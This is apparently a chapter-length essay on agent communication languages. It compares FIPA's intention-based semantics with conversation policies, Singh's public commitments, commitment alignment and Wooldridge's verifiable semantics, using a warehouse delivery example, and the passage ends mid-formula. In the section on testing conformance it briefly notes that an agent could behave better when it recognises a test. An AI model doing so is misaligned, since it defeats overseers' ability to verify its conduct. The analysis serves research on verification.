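There is little evidence that FIPA removed the MCP because of the Maryland comments. Neither FIPA's press release of April 1997 nor its later change history gives a reason, and FIPA's remark about Sally explains only why a sender cannot count on getting a result. The closest thing to testimony is an impression reported by two of FIPA's critics, Labrou and Finin. They wrote later in 1997 that the people working on FIPA's language seemed to share their concern about tying it to one theory of agency.

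The standard itself gives mixed evidence. Labrou and Finin asked how the sender of a question could establish that the receiver had no persistent goal of answering it. The looser precondition in the main text of the 2002 standard avoids this difficulty, so FIPA may have been responding to their comments. But the standard's annex kept the stricter version, along with the single theory of agency that Labrou and Finin objected to most.

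Security, liability and the independence of different owners are sensible reasons to leave out the MCP, but they come from critics or from hindsight. Singh's objection appeared in 1999, probably after FIPA had removed the rule. FIPA gave even less explanation for the other gaps. For example, it called the effects of a cancellation "real world issues", which does not explain why the protocols should ignore them.

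### Rules for conversations

The Maryland researchers wanted to restrict how agents could reply by regulating the order of messages rather than the agents' mental states. Labrou and Finin wrote a grammar for KQML conversations. In one of its patterns, an agent first advertises that it will process a certain question. Another agent may then ask the question, and the first may answer with a "tell" message that has the same content and quotes the question's label. A program can check this by reading the messages. Labrou and Finin suggest a component that monitors an agent's messages, keeps track of its conversations and ensures that it engages only in valid ones.

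At almost any point, an agent may send "sorry", either because it could not respond or because it did not want to. If Sally were busy, this would suit her better than FIPA's "refuse", which an agent uses to assert that the action is infeasible.

The grammar does little to ensure that a question is answered, however. Labrou and Finin began with the principle that a question cannot end a conversation, because the agent that asked has not yet received what it asked for. But the finished grammar also accepts every partial conversation, and they acknowledge that it does not define a complete one. It can detect a reply that does not fit, but an agent can still advertise a service, receive a question and never reply without breaking a rule.

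Greaves, Holmback and Bradshaw, in *What Is a Conversation Policy?*, offer a way to deal with missing replies. They think the main difficulty with a powerful language is that an agent can use the same message for many purposes, or different messages for the same purpose, so the receiver can rarely infer the sender's goal from the message alone. A conversation policy is a public rule that reduces the possibilities. Each policy covers a single feature, such as who may speak next, whether the receiver must acknowledge a message or when the conversation ends. Agents agree on a set of policies for a particular exchange, but each owner decides how its own agent will follow them, which might be with a theorem prover or a simple table of states.

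Policies can also protect an agent from unwanted goals. Suppose agent i informs agent j that it needs help with box017. Under the MCP, j might recognise that i wants help and have to provide it. A KAoS policy forbids i from using "inform" for this purpose, so j can treat the message as information about what i is able to do. If i wants j to act, it has to send a request, which j can reject. But this policy restricts i's reason for sending the message, which j cannot observe, just as it cannot observe FIPA's preconditions.

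Boeing's existing rules did not guarantee follow-through either. In notes on a diagram of a KAoS contract conversation, Greaves and colleagues ask whether the contractor waits indefinitely if no bids arrive, or if the subcontractors never return. They criticise such diagrams for combining decisions about timing, withdrawal and message order. If developers stated these decisions as separate policies, they could add a time limit to a conversation without redesigning the rest.

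A time limit would also help with the three awkward agents. Suppose each of them has to report success, failure or withdrawal by noon on the day it agrees to a job, after which the conversation ends:

- The pessimist withdraws from every job, so its clients soon learn to ask someone else.
- The agent with the full list drops the goal, but a separate monitoring component still has a record of the open conversation and can send the withdrawal.
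- The controller that never gives up reports at noon that it has not succeeded, even though it is still trying.

This works because the policy does not mention goals. For the controller, though, "failure" would have to mean only that it has not finished by noon, whereas FIPA's formula also requires that it has lost the intention.

Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, go further and define the meaning of messages through protocols. They argue that using mental attitudes for this purpose has fundamental limitations. They still use beliefs and intentions to connect what an agent thinks about a message's content with what it does in response. For example, the protocol could specify that a robot may answer a delivery request with "agree" or "refuse", while the robot's own beliefs and goals determine which it sends. They demonstrate their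 approach with two agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, so a protocol-based language can still accommodate the kind of agent FIPA had in mind.

The supporters of conversation rules and the supporters of joint goals partly overlapped. Greaves and colleagues, whose chapter appeared in 2000, had worked with Smith and Cohen in 1998 on designing conversation policies from the theory of joint intentions. The two approaches complement each other because the theory explains why an agent that gives up should tell its partner, and a policy can turn that duty into a message the partner can look for.

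### What the rules can secure

A conversation rule can require an agent to send a message, but it cannot ensure that the message is true. Labrou and colleagues thought it might be useful for a designer to know that other agents would follow such rules, but they did not suggest that following them proved conformance with the language. The table below applies this limit to the delivery of box017, using example rules that do not come from any standard.

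| What the scheduler wants to know | A rule that would help | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Will the robot take the job? | Accept or reject every request within five minutes | Whether the robot means it |
| Is the robot still trying? | Confirm every hour that the job stands | Whether the robot does anything except send confirmations |
| Has the robot stopped? | Report success, failure or withdrawal by noon | Whether the report is true |
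| Do both agents mean the same place? | Repeat the coordinates when accepting | Whether both measure them from the same wall |
| Will a second robot hear about a cancellation? | Pass every cancellation on to any agent working on the same job | Whether the first robot has asked another agent to help |

The second and third rules concern persistence. Unlike FIPA's request protocol, they would let the scheduler act when a message fails to arrive, because its absence would break a rule at a known time. The robot might have crashed or the network might have lost its report, but either way the scheduler would know it was time to ask another robot. The fourth rule would provide some cross-checking, since it would expose a mistyped number, but it would not expose a difference in what the numbers refer to.

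Extra rules add work. Every hourly confirmation is another message, and agents from different firms must first agree on which rules apply. Greaves and colleagues also note that agents could agree to rules that no program can satisfy together. For example, a rule that agents acknowledge every message, including acknowledgements, would conflict with a limit of ten messages per conversation.

Even well-chosen rules may not settle what happens after a breach. If the robot has not sent its report by noon, anyone with the message log can see that. But a rule about when to send reports does not determine whether the robot still owes the scheduler a delivery, or whether the scheduler may release it from the job.

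## The case for public commitments in place of private intentions

When the robot's noon report fails to arrive, the scheduler needs to know whether the robot still owes it a delivery. Munindar Singh wanted the answer to come from the messages themselves. If a robot agreed to deliver box017, its message would create a commitment, a recorded obligation to the scheduler that anyone with access to the messages could look up. The robot would owe the delivery whatever it believed or intended when it agreed.

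### Why definitions should be public

Singh set four criteria for the definitions in an agent communication language. They should be formal, describe what a message means without dictating how an agent handles it, and reflect some intuitive understanding of communication. An observer should also be able to tell whether an agent is following them. He thought every existing approach failed at least one criterion. Plain English descriptions are not formal. Fixed patterns of messages specify an order but no meaning, so designers could replace "agree" with any other label. Definitions like FIPA's fail the last criterion because an observer can't see an agent's beliefs and intentions.

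Singh also argued that communication is public by nature. At an auction, a person who raises a hand has made a bid, even if they only meant to wave to a friend. A shopper who presses "submit" on a website authorises a charge to their card, whatever they intended. Singh wanted messages between agents to work the same way.

Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, illustrate the problem with a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have been mistaken, may have lied, or may have been unsure and wanted to close the sale. Under FIPA's definition of "inform", only the mistaken merchant used the message properly, but the customer would have to audit the merchant's databases to find out which explanation was true. If the message had created a commitment, the merchant would be accountable for the late shipment in all three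 cases.

Chopra and Singh also doubt that a short list of message types, each with one official meaning, can cover the ways a message's meaning varies between applications. A shop that quotes a price is normally offering to sell at that price, whereas a broker who quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade. This objection would apply even if observers could read minds. Chopra and Singh would have the designers of each application define their own messages, using commitments as the common vocabulary.

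They also claim that FIPA's formal definitions are "never used in multiagent systems". They advocate the rival approach and offer no survey to support the claim. France Telecom's ARTIMIS ran on a closely related logic, but it conversed with human callers, so it isn't a clear counterexample.

### What a commitment records

Chopra and Singh write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u). The debtor, x, owes it to the creditor, y, that if condition r holds, x will bring about result u. In their example, the bookseller EBook commits to sending Alice *Brave New World* if she pays $12:

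```
C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW)
```

Two rules govern how the commitment develops, where ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true:

```
C(x, y, r, u) ∧ r  →  C(x, y, ⊤, u)      detach
u                  →  ¬C(x, y, r, u)     discharge
```

When Alice pays, the commitment is "detached", and EBook now owes her the book unconditionally. EBook discharges the commitment by sending the book, which it may also do before she pays.

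Agents can change commitments through five operations:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| create | the debtor, x | x owes u to y if r holds |
| cancel | the debtor, x | the commitment no longer holds |
| release | the creditor, y | the commitment no longer holds |
| delegate | the debtor, x | a new debtor, z, owes the same result to y |
| assign | the creditor, y | x owes the same result to a new creditor, z |

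Chopra and Singh's definition of "delegate" specifies only that the new debtor's commitment comes into force. It doesn't remove the old one, so a designer has to decide whether the original debtor is still answerable.

Singh accepted that an agent can break any commitment, but he expected further commitments, which he called metacommitments, to specify what it then owes. For example, a merchant could commit to giving a customer a discount on the next purchase if it fails to deliver something the customer has paid for. The merchant could break that commitment too, so somebody outside the transaction eventually has to step in. Chopra and Singh call this outside party the context of the commitment. In an eBay auction, the context is eBay itself, which may suspend the account of a winning bidder who doesn't pay.

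The basic form of a commitment has no time limit. If EBook commits to sending a book but names no date, it can do nothing for years without breaking the commitment. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, therefore attach a time interval to each result. They also distinguish results that must become true at some moment in the interval from results that must stay true throughout it. KQML's "achieve" message left open whether agent B should set the torque of motor1 to 5 once or hold it there, and this distinction would settle the question. B would break the first kind of commitment only if the interval ended without the torque reaching 5, but would break the second as soon as the torque changed.

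### Request, agree and cancel

A request is harder to define than a promise because the sender wants someone else to take on a commitment. Singh's table of definitions treats a request as a commitment by the receiver, but he explains this commitment as something the sender expects. The receiver normally owes nothing until it accepts, unless an existing relationship with the sender requires it to comply. The sender also commits to the group in which both agents operate that the receiver will eventually commit to the action. A scheduler has little basis for making that commitment about a robot it has never dealt with, since the robot may refuse.

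Fornara and Colombetti hold that an agent without authority over another can't directly commit it. In their version, a request creates a "precommitment", which names the receiver as debtor but doesn't yet bind it. The receiver can accept, which makes the commitment active (or conditional, if the request had a condition), or reject. If it does neither before a time-out, the precommitment lapses, whereas FIPA's "reply-by" field has no such effect. If a robot delivers the box without sending "agree", as FIPA's request protocol sometimes allows, the precommitment goes straight to fulfilled.

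Chopra and Singh use "cancel" for the debtor's action and "release" for the creditor's, while Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel, so an agent that has agreed to do something can't withdraw on its own. The table compares their versions with FIPA's.

| Event | FIPA | Chopra and Singh | Fornara and Colombetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot agrees | It reports that it intends the delivery | It creates a commitment | It accepts a precommitment, which becomes active |
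| The scheduler changes its mind | It sends "cancel" to report that it has lost the intention | It releases the robot | It cancels the commitment |
| The robot changes its mind | The request protocol has no suitable message | It cancels the commitment, and may owe compensation | It can't withdraw, and breaks the commitment if the deadline passes |

Either version covers a case that FIPA left open, in which a robot drops a job it could still do. Chopra and Singh's suits a busy warehouse better, because a robot that finds a more urgent order at ten o'clock can tell the scheduler then, so the scheduler doesn't find out only at noon. Fornara and Colombetti's gives the scheduler more security, because the robot has to ask permission before dropping the job.

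The report of a job's result also needs a definition, because the scheduler usually relies on it. Singh borrowed the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker makes three claims with each statement, and that a hearer can challenge any of them. A robot that reports a delivery commits itself to the claims that the box is there, that the robot believes this, and that the robot has reason to know it. The scheduler can rarely check the second claim, because it concerns the robot's state of mind, although the robot might expose its insincerity by telling another agent the opposite. Singh therefore kept beliefs and intentions in his definitions as things an agent can be held answerable for.

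Singh later distinguished dialectical commitments, which are to a claim, from practical commitments, which are to bring something about, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008). The robot's "agree" creates a practical commitment, and its report creates a dialectical one. If the robot reports that the box has arrived but the box never does, the robot has broken both commitments.

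Other work also builds on commitments. Verdicchio and Colombetti's *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication* proposes a logical framework for defining messages through commitments. Fornara and Colombetti's *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* uses such messages to construct interaction protocols. *A Social Approach to Communication in Multiagent Systems* (2003) treats commitment as a primitive concept and adds a basic "artificial institution" that lets agents change the commitments between them.

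### More freedom, and a way to stall

A protocol that specifies commitments can leave the order of messages open. If a fixed pattern requires a merchant to ship goods before the customer pays, a customer who pays first violates the protocol, although the merchant would probably not object. In Chopra and Singh's alternative, the merchant's offer commits the merchant to deliver if the customer pays, and the customer's acceptance commits the customer to pay if the merchant delivers. Either party can go first. The customer can even accept before receiving the offer, for instance because it already knows the price it wants to pay.

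These definitions also permit a sale in which nothing happens. After EBook's offer and Alice's acceptance, the two commitments are:

```
C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW)      EBook sends the book if Alice pays
C(Alice, EBook, BNW, $12)      Alice pays if EBook sends the book
```

Alice and EBook have each promised to act if the other does. If both wait, neither condition is met, so neither commitment is detached and nobody has broken one. A deadline for the book doesn't help, because EBook owes the book only once Alice has paid. One of them has to make an unconditional commitment, or a third party such as eBay has to decide who goes first.

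### box017 as a ledger

The three-agent delivery doesn't have this problem, because both robots agree unconditionally. Let D be the result that box017 is at location (12, 19) by noon. The table lists the commitments that arise when i asks j for the delivery, j passes the job to k, and i changes its mind. It uses Fornara and Colombetti's precommitments for the requests and Chopra and Singh's operations for the rest.

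| Step | What happens | Change in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i asks j to deliver the box | A precommitment, with j as debtor |
| 2 | j agrees | C(j, i, ⊤, D): j owes i the delivery |
| 3 | j asks k to deliver the box | A precommitment, with k as debtor |
| 4 | k agrees | C(k, j, ⊤, D): k owes j the delivery |
| 5 | i changes its mind and releases j | j owes i nothing |
| 6 | j acknowledges the release | None |
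| 7 | j sends k nothing | None, so k still owes j the delivery |
| 8 | k delivers the box | k discharges its commitment |

The wasted trip still takes place, and nobody has broken a commitment. Under the theory of joint persistent goals, j would have had to tell k. Here j has the power to release k but no duty to do so. The ledger does make the leftover obligation easy to find, because from step 5 onwards anyone who can see both entries knows that k owes a delivery to an agent that no longer owes it to anybody.

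The agents could close this gap with another commitment. When agreeing to the job, j could also commit that, within five minutes of being released by i, it will release any agent it has engaged. Its silence at step 7 would then break that commitment, although i would notice only if it learned about k.

They could also use delegation. If j delegates the job at step 3, k owes the delivery directly to i, and i itself can release k. But j can't delegate the job just by announcing that k will make the delivery. Chopra and Singh treat that as a design error because it commits k without its consent. They suggest that an agent in k's position first agree to accept delegations from j. When j then instructs it, the agent would create the commitment to i itself.

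The ledger is more useful when a delivery that i still wants goes wrong. In the next table, the noon deadline stands and i has not released anyone.

| Lapse | What the ledger shows | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| k agrees but never sets off | Two broken commitments at noon | k to j, and j to i |
| j accepts a better order and delivers nothing | Nothing until j cancels or noon passes | j to i |
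| j falsely reports the delivery | A false claim, once somebody has checked the location | j to i |
| j never meant to deliver, but k brings the box on time | A discharged commitment | Nobody |
| i and j measure the coordinates from different walls | One entry that both accept and read differently | Unclear until somebody settles what the entry means |

Public commitments improve on FIPA's rules most clearly in the first lapse. Robot j can't excuse itself by blaming k, because j owes i the result whichever robot carries the box. Robot i can hold j to account without knowing that k exists. In a warehouse with several owners, each owner would have a claim against the firm it dealt with.

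The messages make the terms of a commitment public, but somebody still has to establish whether the box is at (12, 19). Fornara and Colombetti assume a "notifier" that marks each result as true or false when the time comes. The bank's software can do this for a payment, but the warehouse needs a sensor or a person to check the box, and the agents have to trust that sensor or person.

### When two records disagree

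Fornara and Colombetti treat the commitments as part of one shared state of the system. If agents from different firms have no shared record, each has to work out who owes what from the messages it has sent and received. Two agents that see the same messages in different orders can reach different answers.

Chopra and Singh (2015) examine this problem in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*. A creditor and debtor are misaligned if the creditor's record contains a commitment that the debtor's record does not. One of their examples involves a seller that repeats an offer just as the buyer turns it down. In the warehouse, the robot could agree to deliver box017 and the scheduler could then release the robot from that commitment. Before the release arrives, the robot sends its agreement again in case the first copy was lost.

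| Order | Messages as the robot sees them | Messages as the scheduler sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends "agree" | Receives "agree" |
| 2 | Sends "agree" again | Sends the release |
| 3 | Receives the release | Receives the second "agree" |
| Conclusion | It owes nothing | The robot owes a delivery |

The scheduler now expects a box that the robot has no plans to bring, even though neither agent has made an error and the network has delivered every message. This mismatch could easily occur in practice, because repeating messages is the usual protection against an unreliable network.

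Chopra and Singh's remedy is to give every commitment a transaction identifier, say 17. Once a release or cancellation closes transaction 17, no later message can create a commitment in it. The scheduler therefore ignores the second "agree", which carries the number 17. To offer the delivery again, the robot has to use a new number.

FIPA's conversation identifier looks similar, but FIPA has no rule that a cancellation closes a conversation to later agreements. Chopra and Singh also put the identifier inside the facts that make up the commitment, so an agent can reason about parts of it. From a commitment to deliver two boxes in transaction 17, a scheduler can infer a commitment to deliver one of them. If the identifier were only a label on the whole commitment, it would be unclear what label the smaller commitment should have.

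Their earlier method had no separate transactions. If a robot owed a scheduler box017 and box018, the method added a single, stronger commitment covering both boxes. Cancelling box018 then had no effect, because the stronger commitment still stood. In some cases, the only way to repair a disagreement over one item was to cancel everything the debtor owed the creditor, which could include a million unrelated deliveries.

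Another mismatch arises when a seller withdraws an offer just as the buyer pays. The buyer believes its payment has detached the commitment, so the seller owes it a book, while the seller believes it withdrew before the payment arrived. Under the 2015 method, the seller's cancellation closes the transaction, and the buyer deletes its claim when it receives the message. Both records then show that the seller owes nothing, but the buyer has paid. A refund would need a commitment in another transaction, and the method doesn't create one.

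### What alignment guarantees

Chopra and Singh prove that misalignment is temporary if agents notify each other of certain events and every message eventually arrives, in any order. A debtor has to tell the creditor when it has achieved the result, and a creditor has to tell the debtor when the condition has come true. Assuming that no message is lost for good avoids the two generals problem, but it sets no time limit on delivery. The proofs are about a model, and Chopra and Singh left for future work an implementation on an agent programming platform and transactions among more than two parties.

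The need for notices is hard to reconcile with Chopra and Singh's earlier statement that any requirement to produce a message violates an agent's autonomy. In 2015 they defended the notices as essential because each agent sees only some of the relevant events. They suggested attaching the notices to other messages to reduce the overhead. These notices are narrower than the ones Smith and Cohen wanted. If a robot privately gives up on box017 at ten o'clock, it doesn't have to tell anyone, because its commitment still stands.

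Alignment is also one-sided, because it rules out a creditor expecting something its debtor doesn't acknowledge but allows a debtor to work on something nobody wants. When k carries box017 across the warehouse after i has changed its mind, the records of j and k are aligned, because both show that k owes j the delivery, and the records of i and j are aligned too. The method misses this failure because it checks each pair of agents separately, and the failure involves all three.

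Of the proposals for agent languages discussed so far, alignment comes closest to cross-checking, although the agents never compare their records. Each agent computes its own, and the rules ensure that the creditor's ends up consistent with the debtor's. The rules cover whether a commitment still holds, but not whether both agents understand it the same way.

### Meeting the terms without the goal

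An agent can fulfil a commitment and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the robot puts box017 down at (12, 19) at eleven o'clock and carries it off a minute later. In Fornara and Colombetti's system, if the commitment only requires the box to be there at some point before noon, it is permanently fulfilled when the robot puts the box down, even though the scheduler no longer has the box. The scheduler could require the box to stay there until five, but the robot could crush the box on the way and still fulfil that commitment.

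FIPA's definitions have the same problem. A robot that intends the box to be at (12, 19) also achieves its goal at eleven o'clock, and it may then drop the goal. The problem arises in both cases because the request gave a location but not the reason for wanting the box there. Commitments do make careful wording more important, because a creditor that complains can appeal only to the terms.

A debtor may also write its terms so loosely that they bind it to nothing, for example by committing to a delivery unless a better order comes in. But the scheduler could see those terms in the ledger and reject the offer. Under FIPA's rules, a robot that agrees unconditionally might still intend to drop the delivery if a better order comes in, without the scheduler ever learning of it.

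An agent that has a commitment but no corresponding goal is harder to detect. Suppose j commits to i that it will report an alarm within a minute if one occurs, and none occurs for a year. Then j's record is clean even if its developer forgot to write the code that watches for alarms. To find out, i would have to set off a test alarm or have j commit to hourly reports from its sensor. FIPA's "request-when" has the same weakness.

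Singh had earlier proposed a definition that does require the goal. The book chapter *Communications* distinguishes the occurrence of a message from its "whole-hearted satisfaction". A request from x to y for result p is satisfied in this sense if p comes true and, until then, y continuously knows how to achieve p and intends to:

```
(y knows how to achieve p  ∧  y intends p)  Until  p
```

If the robot forgets about the box at nine, remembers at eleven and delivers it by noon, it has kept its commitment but has not satisfied the request whole-heartedly. The delay would probably not matter to the scheduler, but two hours of forgetfulness might be disastrous if the robot had promised to watch for alarms. The earlier definition captures that difference, but it depends on facts about the robot that an outsider can't see. It also fails to exclude some accidents. Because it doesn't require y's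 own actions to bring about the result, the request would count as satisfied if another robot happened to move the box while y was still planning the trip.

### Why an agent would keep a commitment

A supporter of mental definitions can reply that a commitment doesn't make anything happen. If the robot's program never consults its record of commitments, the robot will stand still until noon and then be in breach. The scheduler can use the commitment only to assign blame afterwards. To predict whether the box will arrive, it needs to know what the robot believes, what it wants and which other orders it has.

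Singh conceded from the start that beliefs and intentions might suit the design of individual agents, but he objected to using them as the exclusive basis for communication. The two sides therefore disagree less about how agents work than about what a shared standard should define. *Speech acts, commitment and multi-agent communication* compares Cohen and Levesque's approach with Singh's as computational readings of speech act theory, and proposes changes and extensions.

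Goals and commitments can come apart in both directions, as the robot's four possible situations show:

| | The robot owes the delivery | The robot doesn't owe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot has the goal** | It tries to deliver, and must answer for a failure | It may deliver, but the scheduler has no complaint if it stops |
| **The robot lacks the goal** | It must answer for a failure that it is doing nothing to prevent | It does nothing, and owes nothing |

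A developer can keep an agent out of the lower left cell with two rules. The agent adopts a goal whenever it becomes the debtor of an unconditional commitment, and it drops that goal when it has discharged the commitment or the creditor has released the agent from it. The second rule would also fix the problem with cancelled requests in FIPA's annex.

The scheduler, by contrast, starts with a goal it can't achieve alone and looks for an agent that will commit to the result. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* combines goals and commitments in one formal framework for planning. Its test case is a simple purchase in which a customer asks a merchant for a quote and either accepts or rejects it. If the customer accepts, the merchant supplies the goods and the customer pays. The paper reports that earlier theoretical approaches could not handle this scenario once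 it involved several merchants, goods and prices, although practical rule-based systems could.

Such links exist inside each agent, where its owner can change them. Suppose the robot's owner has agreed to pay $5 in compensation for a missed delivery, and another client offers $8 for the same hour. A program that maximises its owner's income will break the first commitment and pay the $5. Its owner gains $3, whereas delivering box017 would have earned nothing. If the late box costs the scheduler's firm $2, the firm comes out ahead as well. But if the box contains blood for an operation, the compensation is of little use, and the scheduler needed to know at ten o'clock whether the robot still intended to come.

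## Can an outsider check what an agent intends?

The hospital waiting for blood needs to know at ten o'clock whether the robot still intends to come. A standard could require the robot to keep its goal, but nobody could enforce that rule without a way to tell whether the robot had kept it, and FIPA admitted that it had none. The duties in Smith and Cohen's theory begin with a change in what an agent privately believes or wants, so they are hard to enforce for the same reason. Singh made this difficulty a main reason for defining messages through public commitments.

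### The conformance problem

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) examines what kind of language definition would let an independent observer determine whether an agent follows it. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) states the problem as deciding whether a given program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it uses that language.

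Checking a message's syntax is trivial compared with checking its meaning, because software needs only the message to confirm that its parentheses match and that each field holds the right kind of value. To make meaning checkable, Wooldridge treats a message's precondition as a specification for the sender's program. If an agent may send "inform" only when it believes the content, the checker has to show that the program believes the content every time it reaches a line that sends "inform". FIPA's preconditions concern beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute those to a program, although computer scientists have long proved facts of this kind about a program's variables.

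Suppose a room agent sets a variable called room12 to 1 when a request arrives. The 1 might mean that the agent believes the room is booked, that it intends to book it, or only that somebody has asked. FIPA's logic relates beliefs and intentions to one another, but it has no rule for deriving an agent's intentions from the contents of its memory. According to *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, a definition in terms of mental states arguably stays neutral about how developers build their agents, but it makes compliance impossible to determine in general.

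### Knowledge in place of belief and intention

In 1999 Wooldridge designed a small language whose definitions do refer to program states. He borrowed a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed systems, the field of Halpern and Moses's work on the two generals. An agent's local state consists of its current place in its program and the values of its variables. The agent cannot tell two moments apart if its local state is the same at both. It knows a statement φ if φ is true at every moment that it cannot tell apart from the present one:

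```
Kᵢ φ holds at moment u  ⇔  φ holds at every moment v of the run
                            at which i's local state is the same as at u
```

If the room agent sets the variable room12 to 1 only after making a booking, and no other program can remove bookings, then Room 12 is booked whenever the variable is 1, so the agent knows it is booked. But if the front desk can delete a booking without notifying the agent, the variable will sometimes be 1 when the room is free, so the agent doesn't know the room is booked. In both cases, the checker can determine whether the agent knows without finding a sentence about Room 12 inside the program.

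The language has four acts. In the table, q W r means that q stays true until r becomes true, or forever if r never does.

| Act | What must hold for the sender, i | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| inform j that φ | i knows φ | Kᵢ φ |
| ask j whether φ | i knows neither φ nor its negation | ¬(Kᵢ φ ∨ Kᵢ ¬φ) |
| commit to action α before φ | i knows that it will perform α before φ becomes true | Kᵢ ¬(¬doᵢ(α) W φ) |
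| refrain from α until φ | i knows that it will not perform α until φ becomes true | Kᵢ (¬doᵢ(α) W φ) |

A robot that sends FIPA's "agree" reports only that it currently intends to act. "Commit" means that the robot will act, so sending it is a misuse if the robot is not going to.

The formula for "commit" doesn't quite match Wooldridge's explanation of it. He writes that if φ never comes true, the agent may never perform α, but the formula rules out every run in which the agent never performs α. This makes no difference when φ is certain to come true, as with a delivery before noon, but it matters for an agent that commits to refilling a printer before the paper runs out. If nobody ever prints, the agent need not refill the printer under Wooldridge's explanation, but the formula still requires a refill at some point. The formula Kᵢ (¬φ W doᵢ(α)) would fit the explanation better.

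Knowledge is also a much higher standard than belief, because nobody can know something false. A robot that sincerely but wrongly reports a delivery has used "inform" properly under FIPA's definitions, but not under Wooldridge's. If the robot's sensor can register a delivery when the box has slid off the shelf, a program that trusts the sensor fails the check, even if the sensor has been right so far. Using "commit" properly is harder still, since the robot would have to know that no forklift will crush box017 on the way. Few robots could guarantee a delivery the way a program in Wooldridge's model can guarantee that it will add 1 to a variable, because actions in that model always succeed and change only the memory of the program that performs them.

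The language has no term for intention, so it replaces FIPA's hardest notion rather than making it checkable. "Refrain" comes closest to a persistent goal. A robot could promise not to delete an order from its queue until the box has arrived or the scheduler has cancelled the order, and a checker with access to the code could confirm that the program never deletes it early. However, a robot that keeps the order in its queue but never reads the queue would also pass.

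### A program of eight lines

Wooldridge illustrates the check with a program for agent i, shown here with the messages in words:

```
0   x := 5
1   if x = 5, go to line 3
2   inform j that x ≠ 5
3   refrain from informing j that x > 6 until x = 7
4   if x > 6, go to line 7
5   x := x + 1
6   go to line 4
7   inform j that x > 6
```

He claims that the program conforms, and he omits the proof, which he calls straightforward but lengthy. The program is short enough to check by hand. It skips line 2, because x is 5 at line 1. At line 3 the agent promises not to announce that x exceeds 6 until x is 7, and to conform it has to know that it will keep this promise. The agent is at line 3 with x equal to 5 only once in the run, so the checker has to look at what follows from there. Lines 4 to 6 raise x to 6 and then to 7. The test at line 4 sends the program to line 7, where it makes the announcement,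 only after x has reached 7, so the agent keeps its promise.

At line 7 the agent has to know that x exceeds 6. Since x is the agent's own variable, it has the same value at all moments the agent cannot tell apart. That value is 7, so the agent knows that x exceeds 6.

If the test at line 4 is changed from x > 6 to x > 5, the program leaves the loop when x is 6 and sends a message that x exceeds 6, which is false. This breaks both the rule for "inform" and the promise the program made at line 3. But both versions send the same two messages in the same order, so someone who reads only the message log can't tell the program that conforms from the one that doesn't.

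The check therefore depends on having the code. It also assumes synchronous messages, so the sender waits until the receiver takes the message. If j crashes before line 3, i waits forever, whereas a FIPA or KQML agent sends its message and continues. The program has one variable, which takes three values after line 0, and it doesn't access anything outside its own memory. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not as a serious rival to FIPA's.

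### What the checker can see

A checker might have an agent's source code, be able to run the agent in tests, or see only the messages it sends in service. Companies usually keep their code private, so a scheduler dealing with another firm's robot will normally have only the messages.

With the source code, a checker can try to prove something about every possible run. For example, it can look for a path through the robot's program that leads from "agree" to the end of the job without a report. It can do the same for a public commitment if it makes assumptions about the warehouse, such as that the aisles stay open. For a persistent goal, it also needs a definition of which program states count as having the goal. To keep the code from competitors, the owner could show it only to an independent auditor, who would then have to confirm that the robot runs the inspected version.

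A checker can test the robot without such a definition by giving it an order, offering it a better one an hour later and seeing whether box017 still arrives. If the robot delivers in all of 1,000 independent trials, the checker can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases under the same conditions. The trials don't cover other conditions, and a robot that recognises a test could behave better during it. When a delivery fails, the checker can't be sure whether the robot dropped its goal or kept it and got stuck.

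A message log can prove a breach only if the breach happens at a definite moment. In computer science, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Wooldridge's rules for synchronous messages include a safety property, that an agent never receives a message nobody has sent, and a liveness property, that somebody eventually receives every message an agent sends. A log can show that the first rule was broken, but no log that ends today can prove that a message will never arrive. FIPA's duty to report after agreeing is also a liveness property. Adding a deadline, such as noon, turns that duty into a safety property, which is why deadlines have come up in every proposal so far.

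| What the checker has | A persistent goal | A duty to report after agreeing | A public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Checkable only with an agreed definition of which program states count as a goal | Checkable for small programs | Checkable for small programs, given assumptions about the surroundings |
| Tests | Tests can reveal failures to follow through, but not their cause | Tests can reveal missing reports, but can't rule them out | Tests can reveal missed results, if the checker can observe the result |
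| Messages only | Not checkable | A breach is visible once a deadline has passed | The debt is visible, but the checker needs other evidence of whether the debtor has paid it |

The table supports Singh's argument for using commitments and protocol duties in open systems. It doesn't show that they are good substitutes for intentions, because neither necessarily reveals before the deadline that a robot has given up.

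### Checking every run by machine

Someone checking a system can use a model checker instead of writing out a proof by hand. A model checker is software that tests a stated property on every possible run of a finite system and, if the property fails, returns a run in which it fails.

Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, applied this method to agent messages with MABLE, a programming language they built for the purpose. Logics of belief lack a link to real programs, which they call the problem of computational grounding. They avoid it by giving each MABLE agent explicit sets of beliefs, desires and intentions, so that an agent intends something if it is in the agent's set of intentions. MABLE translates the agents and the property to be checked into input for SPIN, a freely available model checker.

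In one case study, two agents each start with three beliefs, choose one at random and tell the other about it. Wooldridge and colleagues used SPIN to confirm that whenever agent1 informs agent2 that a equals 10, agent1 believes it. They then deleted the line that gives agent1 this belief and let it send "inform" messages regardless of what it believed, and the same check failed. A developer can instead have MABLE hold back each "inform" until the sender believes its content. This prevents insincere messages, but an agent that never comes to believe the content waits forever, and its partner gets no message.

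The same notation could express FIPA's rule on persistence. The paper doesn't include this claim, but it would look roughly as follows, where [] means "always" and U means "until":

```
[] ( (intend robot delivered) ->
     ( (intend robot delivered) U
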